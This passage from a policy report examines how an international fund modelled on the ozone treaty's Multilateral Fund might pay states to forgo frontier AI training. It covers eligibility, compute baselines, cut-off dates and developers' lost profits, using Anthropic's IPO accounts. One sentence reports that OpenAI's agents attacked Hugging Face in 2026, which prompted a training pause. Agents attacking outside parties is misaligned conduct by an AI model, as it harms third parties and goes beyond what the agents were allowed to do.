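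The donors have better evidence in the HFC figures. The same briefing reports that production and consumption in Article 5 countries began falling in 2023, before most of the fund's HFC projects could have had much effect. A country already well below its limit needs less help to comply. But the decline doesn't show that every country is well below its limit, and growing demand for cooling could reverse it.

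If TEAP's estimate is roughly right, most of the shortfall will fall on HFC projects. Developing countries have to meet the HCFC deadline in 2030, and the fund has to keep its agencies and the national ozone offices running. At TEAP's lowest May figures, HCFC work and these standing costs would take $580 million, leaving $115 million for HFCs against an estimated need of at least $702 million. The revised estimate lowered the bottom of the range by $52 million. Even if that entire reduction came from HCFCs and standing costs, only $167 million would remain for HFCs.

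The committee could postpone projects, approve smaller grants or look for cheaper projects. Postponing projects would move their cost to 2030–2032, when allAfrica reports that the fund will already need an estimated $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion. Adding the smallest possible shortfall, $535 million, would bring that to at least $1.6 billion. Smaller grants would shift the cost to factories and their customers. The committee could reduce grants when it reviews the cost guidelines in 2028.

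## Frontier AI: who could claim, and measured against what

The Multilateral Fund has a list of countries that can claim and records of how many kilograms of controlled substances each one uses. A fund that paid governments to forgo frontier AI development would have to work out from scratch who could claim and what to measure, because proposals to limit AI have mostly relied on other incentives.

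### What the proposals offer

Proposed AI agreements usually offer states access to AI as a reason to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found three inducements besides the wish to reduce risk. States could join an international research project, those behind the frontier could receive AI resources and technology, and members could restrict trade in AI products with outsiders.

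*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of human extinction from AI. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another but would not normally sell them to outsiders. Scher and colleagues also mention security benefits for states that join, and sanctions where those benefits aren't enough.

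Access of this kind doesn't depend on what a state gives up. A state that cancelled a $10 billion training project would get the same right to buy chips as a state that had never planned one.

The plan's payments would go mostly to owners of chips. Governments might buy chips outright or subsidise electricity for owners who move them to monitored sites, and the American government would have to compensate owners if it seized their property. The United States and China, as the first members of the treaty's governing council, would also pay for its regular budget. None of these payments would compensate a state for development it forgoes.

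The closest link to the environmental funds is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It proposes AI development funds for developing countries and names the GEF as a precedent. But that money would help countries obtain and use AI, so they wouldn't have to give anything up to receive it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still listed how to share AI's benefits globally as an open research question.

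An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), cites the Montreal Protocol as a case in which the world moved from CFCs to safer HFCs. It uses the treaty as a precedent for restricting a dangerous technology but does not adopt its method of payment. Scher and colleagues' draft has no incremental-cost formula either, and Scholefield and colleagues don't list one among the inducements they found. The analysis below is therefore this report's own application of the environmental funds' rules to AI.

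### Who would qualify

A limit on frontier training would affect three groups of states very differently.

| Group | Position today | Training that a limit would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer states | Their firms train frontier models | Current training and its growth |
| Builder states | They are acquiring the chips, data centres and staff to do so | Planned training |
| User states | They buy or download models from elsewhere | None of their own |

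The United States and China are the clearest developer states. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Builder states resemble China and India in 1990, when both used small amounts of CFCs but planned to expand. User states would miss out on better models that others would have trained, but they have no frontier training to reduce. They would still have some compliance costs, since Scher and colleagues' draft gives each member 120 days to find and register every sizeable cluster of AI chips on its territory. The Multilateral Fund pays small countries fixed sums for similar work, such as training customs officers.

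The ozone treaty sets its limit for low use at 0.3 kilograms per person a year. This made sense because larger populations need more refrigerators, and a kilogram does similar damage wherever it escapes.

A limit per person would work badly for AI. Suppose a country could claim if it had no more than one chip for every 1,000 people, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. A country of 1.4 billion people could own 1.4 million chips and still qualify, though Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 could reach the draft treaty's training limit in under three hours. A country of one million people with 2,000 chips would not qualify.

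The fund could instead exclude any country whose firms have trained a model above a fixed limit. This rule would be easier to defend because the danger comes from individual powerful models, not average use. But almost every country would qualify, including many rich ones, so the fund would also have to require, as the ozone treaty does, that recipients be developing countries. The eligible countries would then be mostly user states and some builder states, so the fund would be paying the countries that have the least training to give up.

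Under the ozone treaty, the heaviest users also went unpaid. Developed countries met their own costs, and the fund paid developing countries so that their growing use wouldn't cancel out the reductions. Paying countries with low use could serve the same purpose for AI if the United States and China first agreed to limit themselves at their own expense. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Paying the builder states would then be worth a good deal to the two leaders.

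A fund meant to pay the leading AI countries could not limit eligibility to low users of AI. China is an Article 5 country under the ozone treaty, but it could hardly qualify as a low user of AI. The United States would fail on both income and use. If the fund made an exception for it and also copied the ozone fund's way of sharing costs, the United States would be one of the largest contributors. With a 25 percent share, it would supply $25 billion of a $100 billion grant to itself, and China would have to help pay the rest to its main rival. Two rivals of this size would be more likely to accept limits in return for limits, as they would under Scher and colleagues' draft, than to send each other money.

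### What to count

The fund also needs a unit for measuring what claimants give up. Most proposals set their limits in training compute, the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute is easier to define and measure than the model's abilities. But the proposed limits that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

These limits also apply to each training run, but a payment formula needs a national total. Suppose a country carries out ten runs of 10^25 FLOP a year, for a total of 10^26. Under a limit of 10^24 per run, it could reach the same total with a hundred smaller runs. It would have stopped training its most powerful models, but its total computing would not have fallen. If the fund counted only operations in runs above the limit, it would record a drop to zero and might pay the country for computing it had only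 split into smaller runs.

The same amount of compute also produces more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run two years later would need only one-ninth of the operations to produce an equally capable model. A kilogram of a given CFC, by contrast, does much the same damage whichever year it escapes. Finke points out that a cap on training compute wouldn't pause AI development, because better data and methods would continue to improve the models. The draft treaty tries to address this by also restricting research, which would give claimants a second loss to measure.

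Installed chips are easier to inspect. They have serial numbers, sellers keep records of them, and large data centres are visible from space. Scher and colleagues would require members to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility and to update their registers every 90 days. But the same chips can train new models or run existing ones, and the draft allows members to keep running existing models under supervision. A country could therefore stop all its frontier training and keep every chip, and a count of chips would show no reduction. The Multilateral Fund had a similar difficulty with the two uses of HCFC-22.

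A chip count would also miss some chips, at least at first. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A government would have to reveal such chips to be paid for them, which could be a useful side effect. But the payments would also reward buyers who evaded American export controls, and the United States would presumably refuse to finance that.

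The payers care most about what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits on that basis. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Scholefield and colleagues describe one campaign group's proposal to regulate models expected to exceed GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and the group acknowledged that such predictions are difficult. The problem is worse for a payment, because the fund would have to compare the country's real models with ones it never trained, and the claimant would have every reason to exaggerate how capable those models would have been.

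Total compute in runs above the limit is probably the best of these units, if inspectors can watch for divided runs and the fund adjusts for better methods. The adjustment would resemble the ozone treaty's weights for different gases, but it would have to be revised every year.

### Past use or expected growth

A past quantity was a reasonable starting point for most ozone projects, because a refrigerator factory usually makes about as many refrigerators each year as it did the year before. Frontier AI has grown far too quickly for a past quantity to work as a starting point. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the computing used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year.

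If training compute grows fivefold each year, a country that used 100 units this year would use 500 next year and 2,500 the year after. A baseline projected two years ahead is therefore 25 times as large as one frozen at this year's level. With fourfold growth, it is 16 times as large. The following figures assume fivefold growth and an invented price of $1 million for each unit the country gives up in the second year.

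| Limit in year two | Payment from frozen baseline | Payment from projected baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units (no growth) | $0 | $2.4 billion |
| 50 units (half of today's use) | $50 million | $2.45 billion |
| 0 units (complete stop) | $100 million | $2.5 billion |

With a frozen baseline, a country that agrees not to increase its training receives nothing, although it gives up 96 percent of the training it would otherwise have done. With a projected baseline, nearly all the money pays for computing that has never taken place, and the country receives about the same amount whether it stops increasing its training or stops training altogether. The two starting points in the earlier HFC example differ by only about a quarter.

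The frozen baseline is plainly wrong as a forecast, but an auditor can check it. One way to constrain a projection is the GEF's 1996 requirement that a baseline be realistic to finance. If a training run cost $1 billion today and computing became no cheaper, a run 25 times as large would cost $25 billion. A claimant whose baseline included that run would have to show where the money was coming from.

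Developer states might be able to support a claim with their record of rising training costs. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), training GPT-3 cost about $2.1 million and training GPT-4 about $41 million, and companies' plans pointed to $1 billion and then $10 billion for later generations. A builder state without such a record would be asking the fund to accept a forecast based on the growth of other countries' training costs.

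Building sites and chip orders can support a forecast for the coming year, but construction may not have begun on many of the data centres needed for the second year's growth. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for a very large data centre is 12 months, and that developers finished one frontier facility in about four months.

The payer can influence the baseline too. If the United States tightened its controls on chip exports before the negotiations, a country that relied on American chips would expect to train less, and its incremental cost would fall. The country could argue that the controls were part of the same effort to restrain it, so the baseline should exclude them. The formula has no rule for a payer that first restricts an activity and then offers to pay a country to give up the rest.

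### Building in order to be paid

Any payment based on capacity rewards states for acquiring more of it before the rules take effect. Finke worries about a similar incentive near the end of an agreement, when developers who expected a limit to expire would use the remaining time to prepare for expansion. The incentive before an agreement could be stronger, because a developer that built a data centre could claim payment for it if the talks succeeded and train models there if they failed.

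The fund would therefore need a cut-off date, after which new chips and data centres would not qualify for compensation. The ozone fund gave most countries more than three years' notice of its cut-off for HFC equipment. That would be far too long for AI, because three years of fivefold annual growth would multiply a baseline by 125, and a developer could finish several data centres in that time. The date would have to be no later than the day governments announced the talks, and preferably earlier. The ozone fund's 1995 cut-off is a better model because it took effect in the same week the committee met.

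If the fund set a cut-off date for equipment, it would also need one for forecasts. Otherwise a state could stop buying chips on that date and still claim for the growth it said it had planned. The fund could accept only projects that had signed contracts and secured finance before the date. That would exclude most of the second year's growth in the example above, so the baseline would be much closer to 100 units than to 2,500.

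This protects the payers but disadvantages latecomers. If a country's stock of chips grew fivefold in a year, a cut-off set at the start of that year would exclude four-fifths of the chips it owned at the end. A country that was about to begin would receive nothing, even if it gave up its whole future AI industry. Its position would be the same as that of the country that turned away investors because of its CFC quota.

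The HFC rules softened this problem by giving ten countries a cut-off date four years later than the rest. For AI, a later date would let builder states build during the years the agreement was meant to control. Companies from developer states could also move chips to builder states to qualify, unless the treaty controlled transfers, as Scher and colleagues' draft would.

Access to existing AI may suit latecomers better than a payment. They wouldn't have to prove what they would have built, and they would have no reason to start building just to qualify for money. The paper proposing the draft treaty also suggests pooled resources, which would spare countries the cost of a fully independent AI programme. But a builder state may want its own programme so that it doesn't depend on Washington or Beijing, each of which could veto decisions under the draft.

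### Pauses that developers choose

Some developers have already paused some training without being paid to. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in 2026 after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Axios reported that August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its post that month, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

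Under the formula, such a pause belongs in the baseline, because these companies acted without an agreement. The Multilateral Fund probably had a similar reason for its deduction for exporters.

The deduction for a short pause would be small. If a treaty stopped a company's training for a year and the company would have paused for two weeks anyway, 50 of the 52 weeks would still be incremental. The deduction might be zero, because a company that resumes after two weeks can make up the lost work. The deduction for a pause with no end date is much harder to calculate. In September 2026 OpenAI announced another pause and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. If a treaty had taken effect the next day, the fund would have had to guess whether OpenAI would otherwise have paused for three weeks or a year.

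The claimant would also be a state, not a company. If one American company pauses and another trains more in response, the country's total training may not fall, so the fund would have to forecast how every developer in the country would respond when others held back.

Deducting voluntary restraint is correct by the formula but gives developers a bad incentive. Two companies might have identical plans, except that only one would stop for six months to fix a safety problem. In a year-long halt, the careful company's country could claim for six months and the reckless company's country for twelve. Once developers and governments expected payment, they would have a reason to put off voluntary pauses, or at least to avoid promising any.

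An AI fund could borrow the GEF's "environmentally reasonable" baseline. It would assume that every developer would have met some minimum safety standard, and refuse to pay for pauses that the standard required. Both countries would then receive the same amount. But agreeing on a safety standard for frontier AI would be at least as hard as agreeing on what "environmentally reasonable" means. Alternatively, the fund could ignore voluntary pauses and pay both countries for the full twelve months. This would cost more, but developers could pause voluntarily without reducing their country's payment.

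### A state's own gain in safety

Even when restraint is incremental, the state that accepts it also benefits, because its own people are safer if nobody builds a dangerous model. The GEF's old dispute over gross and net cost was about whether to subtract this kind of gain. The same question arises for frontier AI, with much larger sums at stake.

It isn't obvious which gain to subtract. Suppose a state's gross cost of stopping is $50 billion. Its own restraint gives its people $20 billion worth of safety, and other states' restraint under the same treaty gives them another $60 billion. Subtracting only the gain from the state's own restraint leaves a net cost of $30 billion. Subtracting the gain from the whole treaty leaves minus $30 billion, so the state should join without being paid.

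The choice depends on what would happen if the state stayed out. If the treaty would collapse, as it probably would without the United States or China, the state would lose the whole $80 billion of safety by refusing, so it has good reason to join unpaid. If the others would go ahead anyway, a smaller state could refuse and still enjoy most of the benefit, so only the $20 billion counts in its decision. A net rule would therefore pay the states that matter least to the treaty, while the most important ones would be expected to join unpaid.

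The environmental precedents favour paying the gross cost, since neither the GEF's 1996 policy nor the World Bank's reading of the ozone treaty fully deducted a country's own environmental gains. A payer could object that cleaner local air was a side effect of a climate project, whereas safety is the whole purpose of an AI limit and the recipient shares in it fully. The objection is fair in principle, but deducting the recipient's safety gain would require a figure for the danger, and experts are far from agreeing on one. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, and the rest saw a smaller chance.

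Governments would also have a reason to misstate their views on the danger. Under a net rule, a government that said it saw no danger could claim the full $50 billion, while one that acknowledged a 10 percent risk of extinction could claim nothing, because its safety gain would be larger than almost any economic loss. User states would gain safety without giving up any training of their own, so their net cost would be negative. Under a literal reading of the formula, they would have to pay into the fund, however poor they were.

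## Frontier AI: which losses the formula would have to count

An AI fund that had settled who can claim and which baseline to use would still have to decide which losses to pay for. A state would make the claim, but its AI developers would bear most of the losses that an auditor could check. The Indicative List and the HFC guidelines in UNEP's 2025 report already cover similar losses at factories.

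| Cost the ozone fund accepts | AI counterpart | Evidence for a claim | Deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired or idle capacity | Unused chips and data centres | Invoices, chip registers, resale prices | Resale value, income from permitted uses |
| Conversion | Adapting sites to permitted work | Contractors' bills | Avoidable upgrades |
| Retraining and displaced workers | Staff who trained frontier models | Payroll records | Pay from new jobs |
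| Patents, royalties, imported substitutes | Access to permitted models | Prices and usage records | Access the country would have bought anyway |
| Research on alternatives | Research on safer methods | Budgets and staff time | Research already under way |
| Customs training and action against smuggling | Chip inspections and model audits | Agencies' budgets | Checks that existing law requires |
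| Lost profit | Earnings from models never trained | Past accounts, signed orders | Spending saved, earnings from permitted work |

The fullest public evidence on these costs comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first major frontier developer to sell shares to the public. It had to publish its accounts before the sale. The United States would be an unlikely claimant, but the accounts show how much an auditor could establish about any large developer.

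### Chips and data centres

Under the UNEP list, evaluators should consider how far existing infrastructure could serve other uses. A CFC reactor has few other uses, but an AI chip that has been training new models can run existing ones instead. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download, can keep older chips useful. If an agreement allowed chips to keep running existing models, few would have to stand idle, and the claim for retired equipment would be small.

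The chips' owners could still lose money. Anthropic used about two-thirds of its computing in the first half of 2026 for training, research and its own staff, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Moving all of that to customers would roughly triple the computing available to serve them. If every developer did this at once, the price of computing would probably fall, and chips would lose value even while in use.

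The size of that loss depends on how the fund values a chip. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes four methods: the purchase price less depreciation, the chip's future earnings in its owner's business, its resale price, and the cost of buying the same capability today. The depreciated purchase price and the resale price are very different for a hypothetical chip that cost $30,000 a year ago.

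| Method | Value today |
|---|---|
| Purchase price, depreciated over three years | $20,000 |
| Purchase price, depreciated over six years | $25,000 |
| Resale price, at 158 percent of the original price | $47,400 |

The 158 percent is a real figure for Nvidia's B200 chip in September 2026, which TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200* attributes to the data company Silicon Data. The two lifetimes come from a dispute over company accounts. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that companies use about six years and critics argue for three, although the hardware lasts seven to nine. At one American computing centre, technicians replaced fewer than 1 percent of the chips a year. A chip's economic life therefore ends when newer chips make it too expensive to run, rather than when it breaks down.

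Owners have some freedom to choose the lifetime. Meta's 2025 depreciation fell by $2.92 billion when it lengthened the lifetime of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026). Slower depreciation also leaves equipment with a higher value in the accounts, so a claimant could enlarge its claim by assuming a longer lifetime. An AI fund would need to set the lifetime for every claimant.

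A resale price doesn't depend on the owner's assumptions. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports a new marketplace, which gives auditors another place to find one. But the high prices of 2026 reflect a shortage that an agreement would probably ease. If the agreement caused the hypothetical chip's price to fall from $47,400 to $30,000, its owner would lose $17,400, measured by resale price. Under the purchase-price method the owner would lose nothing, because the chip would still sell for more than its value in the accounts. A fund that wanted to reimburse investment rather than lost market gains would choose the purchase-price method.

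Rents have the same problem, and they also depend on how they are measured. In October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Renting 100,000 chips all year would cost $2.4 billion at the transaction price and $3.1 billion at the advertised one. The transaction price is the better evidence, because a seller can advertise any price. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents 9 to 143 percent higher than steady depreciation over six years would imply. If owners can still rent out their chips at such prices, the fund should deduct that income.

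Buildings are easier to reuse. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that chips and other gear make up about 80 percent of a data centre's cost, and another tenant may be able to use the rest. The fund would need invoices, because industry averages are unreliable. *Le GPU non perdono valore* (Multiplayer.it) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the cost of a gigawatt of capacity at roughly $15 billion, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia put it at about $50 billion, probably because they counted different equipment.

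### Rented computing power

A frontier developer may own very little of this equipment. Anthropic spent $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with about $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. It rents most of its capacity under long contracts. Tully counts $630 billion of such deals and finds that 70 percent of their value is non-cancellable. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* repeats an earlier Reuters figure, that about 80 percent of at least $518 billion was non-cancellable.

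Suppose a developer rents $1 billion of computing a year for training and can cancel only 30 percent of it. If it stops training, it saves $300 million and still owes $700 million. The $700 million appears in both the baseline and the alternative, so its incremental cost is zero when only spending is compared, even though the developer can no longer use that computing as planned. The "enforced idleness" item in the Indicative List could cover this loss, since it doesn't require the claimant to own the plant. The fund would deduct whatever the developer earned by subletting the capacity or using it for permitted work.

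An auditor would have to read each contract because the terms for leaving differ. Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, Tom's Hardware reports, but it owes Amazon and Google minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. The auditor would also have to check claims from the companies supplying the capacity, since Amazon loses nothing while Anthropic keeps paying it. If a government cancelled the contract by law, Amazon would bear the loss instead, and the fund should then pay Amazon's country rather than Anthropic's if the two differed.

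### Conversion, staff and access

Conversion costs would fit the formula well. An agreement might require a developer to move chips to a monitored building or to change the connections that let thousands of them train one model. The fund would take the cost from contractors' bills and deduct the price of any faster chips the developer bought during the move. The HFC guidelines cover the safe introduction of flammable and toxic substitutes. An AI fund could similarly pay to protect permitted models from theft or misuse, if the developer would not have protected them anyway.

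Suppose an AI researcher loses a job that paid $800,000 a year and takes six months to find another at $600,000. The researcher loses $500,000 in the first year, which payroll records can prove. Many AI researchers also own shares in their employer, and these would lose value if the company stopped training models. But a share's value depends on the company's expected profits, so a fund that paid for the lost profits should not also pay for the fall in share value.

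Licences matter most to a country that gives up plans for its own model and has to use someone else's. Ornn Data calculated that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. If a ministry needs ten million tasks a year and each costs $1 on a closed model, it would spend $10 million on the closed model or about $2 million on the open one. The rule is that evaluators choose the most cost-effective option, so the fund would normally pay the lower sum. It would also deduct what the ministry would have spent on running the country's own model, which could cancel the claim. The ministry might object that the cheaper model is worse at its work, so the fund would need tests on that work, not just a general ranking.

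### Research and monitoring

The Multilateral Fund pays for research to adapt a known technology or make an existing substitute cheaper. But there is no agreed method yet for making very powerful AI safe, so a claim for research costs would have no obvious upper limit, and the fund couldn't judge it by whether the research succeeded.

Budgets and time sheets could show what a laboratory spent. The fund would deduct the cost of safety research the laboratory was already doing, and it would have to avoid paying ten countries for the same work. It would also need technical reviewers, because research that makes models more reliable can also make them more capable. A fixed research budget that laboratories competed for would be easier to control than a right to reimbursement.

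Monitoring is simpler. Scholefield and colleagues propose compulsory audits of models, information security and company governance, supervised by a network of AI safety institutes. A country that would not otherwise carry them out could claim almost their whole cost, just as developing countries receive the full cost of their reports under the climate convention. The amount of testing would still be open to dispute. The same review notes that nobody knows how to design tests of AI models that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, so an inspector could always ask for another one. The ozone fund's fixed sums for small countries would be a good precedent for settling this.

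### Why stopping can look free

All of these costs may be small compared with the money a developer saves by not training. The closed refrigerator factory had a negative incremental cost because the formula counted its savings but not its lost sales. A frontier developer has the same problem on a much larger scale, because training is one of its biggest expenses and produces no revenue until the model is ready.

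In the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. Without that spending, and with the same revenue, it would have made an operating profit of about $5.2 billion. If the formula compared only spending, Anthropic would owe the fund $5.9 billion for six months of not training.

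Part of this saving would be real. Anthropic's existing models would still earn money, and the company keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Demand has also exceeded its computing capacity, so it could use some of its training chips to serve more customers. A halt might make the company richer for a few months, though its non-cancellable contracts would reduce the saving.

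The company would lose revenue later, when customers left for newer models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes Anthropic to be claiming in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI. But that loss depends on whether the rivals are still training. If the agreement stopped them too, customers would have no better models to switch to, and existing models would keep their value for longer. An auditor therefore can't work out one developer's loss from its accounts without also knowing which other developers have to stop.

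### An invented three-year claim

A hypothetical developer expects revenue of $5.0 billion over three years and spending of $1.5 billion. Under an agreement, it stops frontier training and sells access to its existing models. Its revenue falls to $2.0 billion and its spending to $0.8 billion. It also retires equipment worth $0.75 billion, which has no resale value and would have worn out by the end of the three years. The developer bought the equipment before the agreement, so neither spending figure includes it. The calculation ignores discounting.

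| Method | Calculation, in billions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending alone | 0.8 − 1.5 | −$0.7 billion |
| Spending plus retired equipment | −0.7 + 0.75 | $0.05 billion |
| Lost profit | (5.0 − 1.5) − (2.0 − 0.8) | $2.3 billion |
| Lost profit, with expected revenue halved | (2.5 − 1.5) − (2.0 − 0.8) | −$0.2 billion |

Under the first method, the developer would pay the fund $700 million and also give up most of its business. Under the second, it would receive $50 million, which is no more convincing. That figure is positive only because the equipment happens to be worth slightly more than the spending saved, and it would be the same whether the developer had expected revenue of $5 billion or $50 billion.

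Lost profit is the only one of the three that measures what the developer gives up. The developer would have made a profit of $3.5 billion and now makes $1.2 billion, so it is $2.3 billion worse off. A claim for that amount is more than three times the Multilateral Fund's budget for 2027 to 2029.

The developer might ask to be paid for the equipment as well, for a total of $3.05 billion. As with a closed CFC plant, this would count one loss twice, because the lost profit already includes what the equipment would have earned. But if the retired chips would still have been worth $0.2 billion after the three years covered by the claim, the developer could add that amount, because the lost profit doesn't include it.

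A fixed term can also make the claim too low. Suppose $0.4 billion of the baseline spending was for training a model that would go on sale in year four. The agreement saves the developer that money, and the calculation deducts the saving, but the model's revenue falls outside the three years. Leaving out this spending raises the claim to $2.7 billion. The fund should either leave it out or count the later revenue. It would have to ask the developer which training runs were for which models.

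The last row of the table is the most troubling for the payers, because a developer that would have earned only $2.5 billion without the agreement gains $0.2 billion from it and should receive nothing. Even overestimating that baseline revenue by $0.5 billion, a tenth of the developer's forecast, raises a claim that should have been $1.8 billion to $2.3 billion. Revenue under the agreement matters just as much. If rivals also stop and the existing models bring in $4.0 billion instead of $2.0 billion at the same cost, the original claim falls from $2.3 billion to $0.3 billion. The fund could correct the estimate of revenue under the agreement after three years using the developer's accounts, but the baseline revenue would never appear in any accounts.

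### How far accounts can support the forecast

An auditor would first have to decide what counts as profit. Tully and Hindustan Times give four figures for Anthropic's results in the same six months of 2026.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Net result | −$80.7 billion |
| Operating result | −$0.69 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | $1.62 billion |
| Cash from operations | $3.93 billion |

The net result is of little use for a claim, because the loss came largely from the company becoming more valuable. That raised the value of notes that investors could exchange for shares, which accounted for $72.4 billion of the loss. Cash from operations is closest to the cash earnings needed for a closure claim, but it leaves out what Anthropic pays its staff in shares. Shareholders bear that cost, so the fund should deduct it.

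Even an agreed measure could change sharply from one quarter to the next. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its revenue rose by 47 percent, but it bought a great deal of expensive short-term computing. Extending the second quarter's result over three years gives a profit of $11.7 billion, while extending the third quarter's gives a loss of $6.8 billion. A careful forecaster wouldn't do either, but each side in a negotiation would have a published figure to start from.

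Revenue has grown so fast that past accounts are a poor guide even to the next year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier. By 31 October it was earning at an annual rate of $81 billion, $10 billion more than a month before, according to Khaleej Times. A claimant could argue that this growth would continue, and a payer could reply that competitors and the cost of computing would slow it. Signed orders would help settle the forecast for the first year, though many customers pay only for what they use.

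A fund could make a rough estimate of the loss, without relying on the claimant's own forecast, by comparing the developer's stock market value before and after an agreement is announced. Investors valued Anthropic, for example, at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026. But the change in value would include profits expected decades after a three-year claim ended, and share prices might already have fallen while governments were negotiating.

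A forecast also has to allow for the developer's own choices. Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. An auditor therefore couldn't assume that Anthropic would have trained every model that looked profitable.

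Claims for CFC closures had an end date, since the treaty would have ended nearly all production by 2010 anyway. A claim for frontier AI has no such date, so the parties would have to choose one. Finke recommends that an agreement begin with a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development. Payments could cover the same period, and a developer still subject to the limit afterwards could make a new claim based on more recent evidence.

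### Losses beyond the developer

A government that gives up frontier AI might worry about lower productivity and tax revenue, fewer scientific discoveries and a weaker position against its rivals, as well as its companies' lost profits. The Multilateral Fund's rules have no price for these wider losses, although its parties can add items to the Indicative List. The GEF's old policy included opportunity costs in principle, but its projects seldom counted them.

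Users lose when they go without a model that would have been worth more to them than its price. Suppose an accounting firm would have paid $1,000 for a better model and saved $5,000 of work. The developer loses at most $1,000 in profit, and the firm loses another $4,000. Economists could estimate such losses from trials that compare people working with and without AI, but they would have to compare the missing model with the permitted one, which may become cheaper. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40 percent less per task than the model before it. If the users live abroad, their loss doesn't belong to the claimant.

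The range of possible losses is much wider for a whole economy. Finke assumes that governments negotiating an agreement would expect unrestricted AI to bring a substantial, sustained rise in economic growth, but does not estimate what losing it would cost. If frontier AI raised growth in a $1 trillion economy from 2 percent a year to 3 percent, giving it up would cost about $62 billion over three years. If AI raised growth to only 2.1 percent, the cost would be about $6 billion. No auditor could determine which forecast was right, and the two costs differ by more than twenty times the invented developer's lost profit. Some of the growth might also be delayed rather than lost, because the models could arrive after the agreement ended.

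Adding lost tax on the developer's profit to the claim would count it twice if the government taxes the fund's payment. If the invented developer's $2.3 billion of lost profit would have been taxed at 25 percent, its government loses $575 million. But if the fund pays the developer $2.3 billion and the government taxes that payment at the same rate, it gets the $575 million back. Taxing the payment would not recover the taxes that users would have paid on higher incomes, which are as hard to forecast as the incomes.

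Undiscovered scientific results have no market price, and many would benefit the whole world. If a frontier model would have helped find a new medicine, patients in the paying countries lose it too. The claimant could reasonably ask for compensation for its own patients' share of that loss, but not everyone's. The rest of the loss gives the payers reason to question whether the limit is worth having, and would make them willing to pay less for it.

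Strategic position is harder still, because one country's loss can be another's gain. If the leader and its nearest rival both stop, the leader gives up the chance to extend its lead and the rival gives up the chance to catch up. Each could claim compensation for the advantage it hoped to win over the other, although they couldn't both have won it. Money is also a poor substitute for security, since it would not make a government that feared losing a war feel safer. Other terms of the agreement may do more to reassure governments. Finke, for example, suggests letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could stay ahead if a country outside the agreement began building a competitive data centre.

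### Whether to pay for the wider losses

The case for counting the wider losses is that governments will count them. If a government thinks it is giving up $20 billion of growth, an offer of $2.3 billion for its developers will not persuade it, even if an auditor has checked the figure carefully, or it may accept the money and then do little to enforce the limit. Paying only the developers also gives the users, workers and regions that expected to benefit from AI a reason to oppose the agreement. The GEF's Ghana forest project risked similar opposition from local communities.

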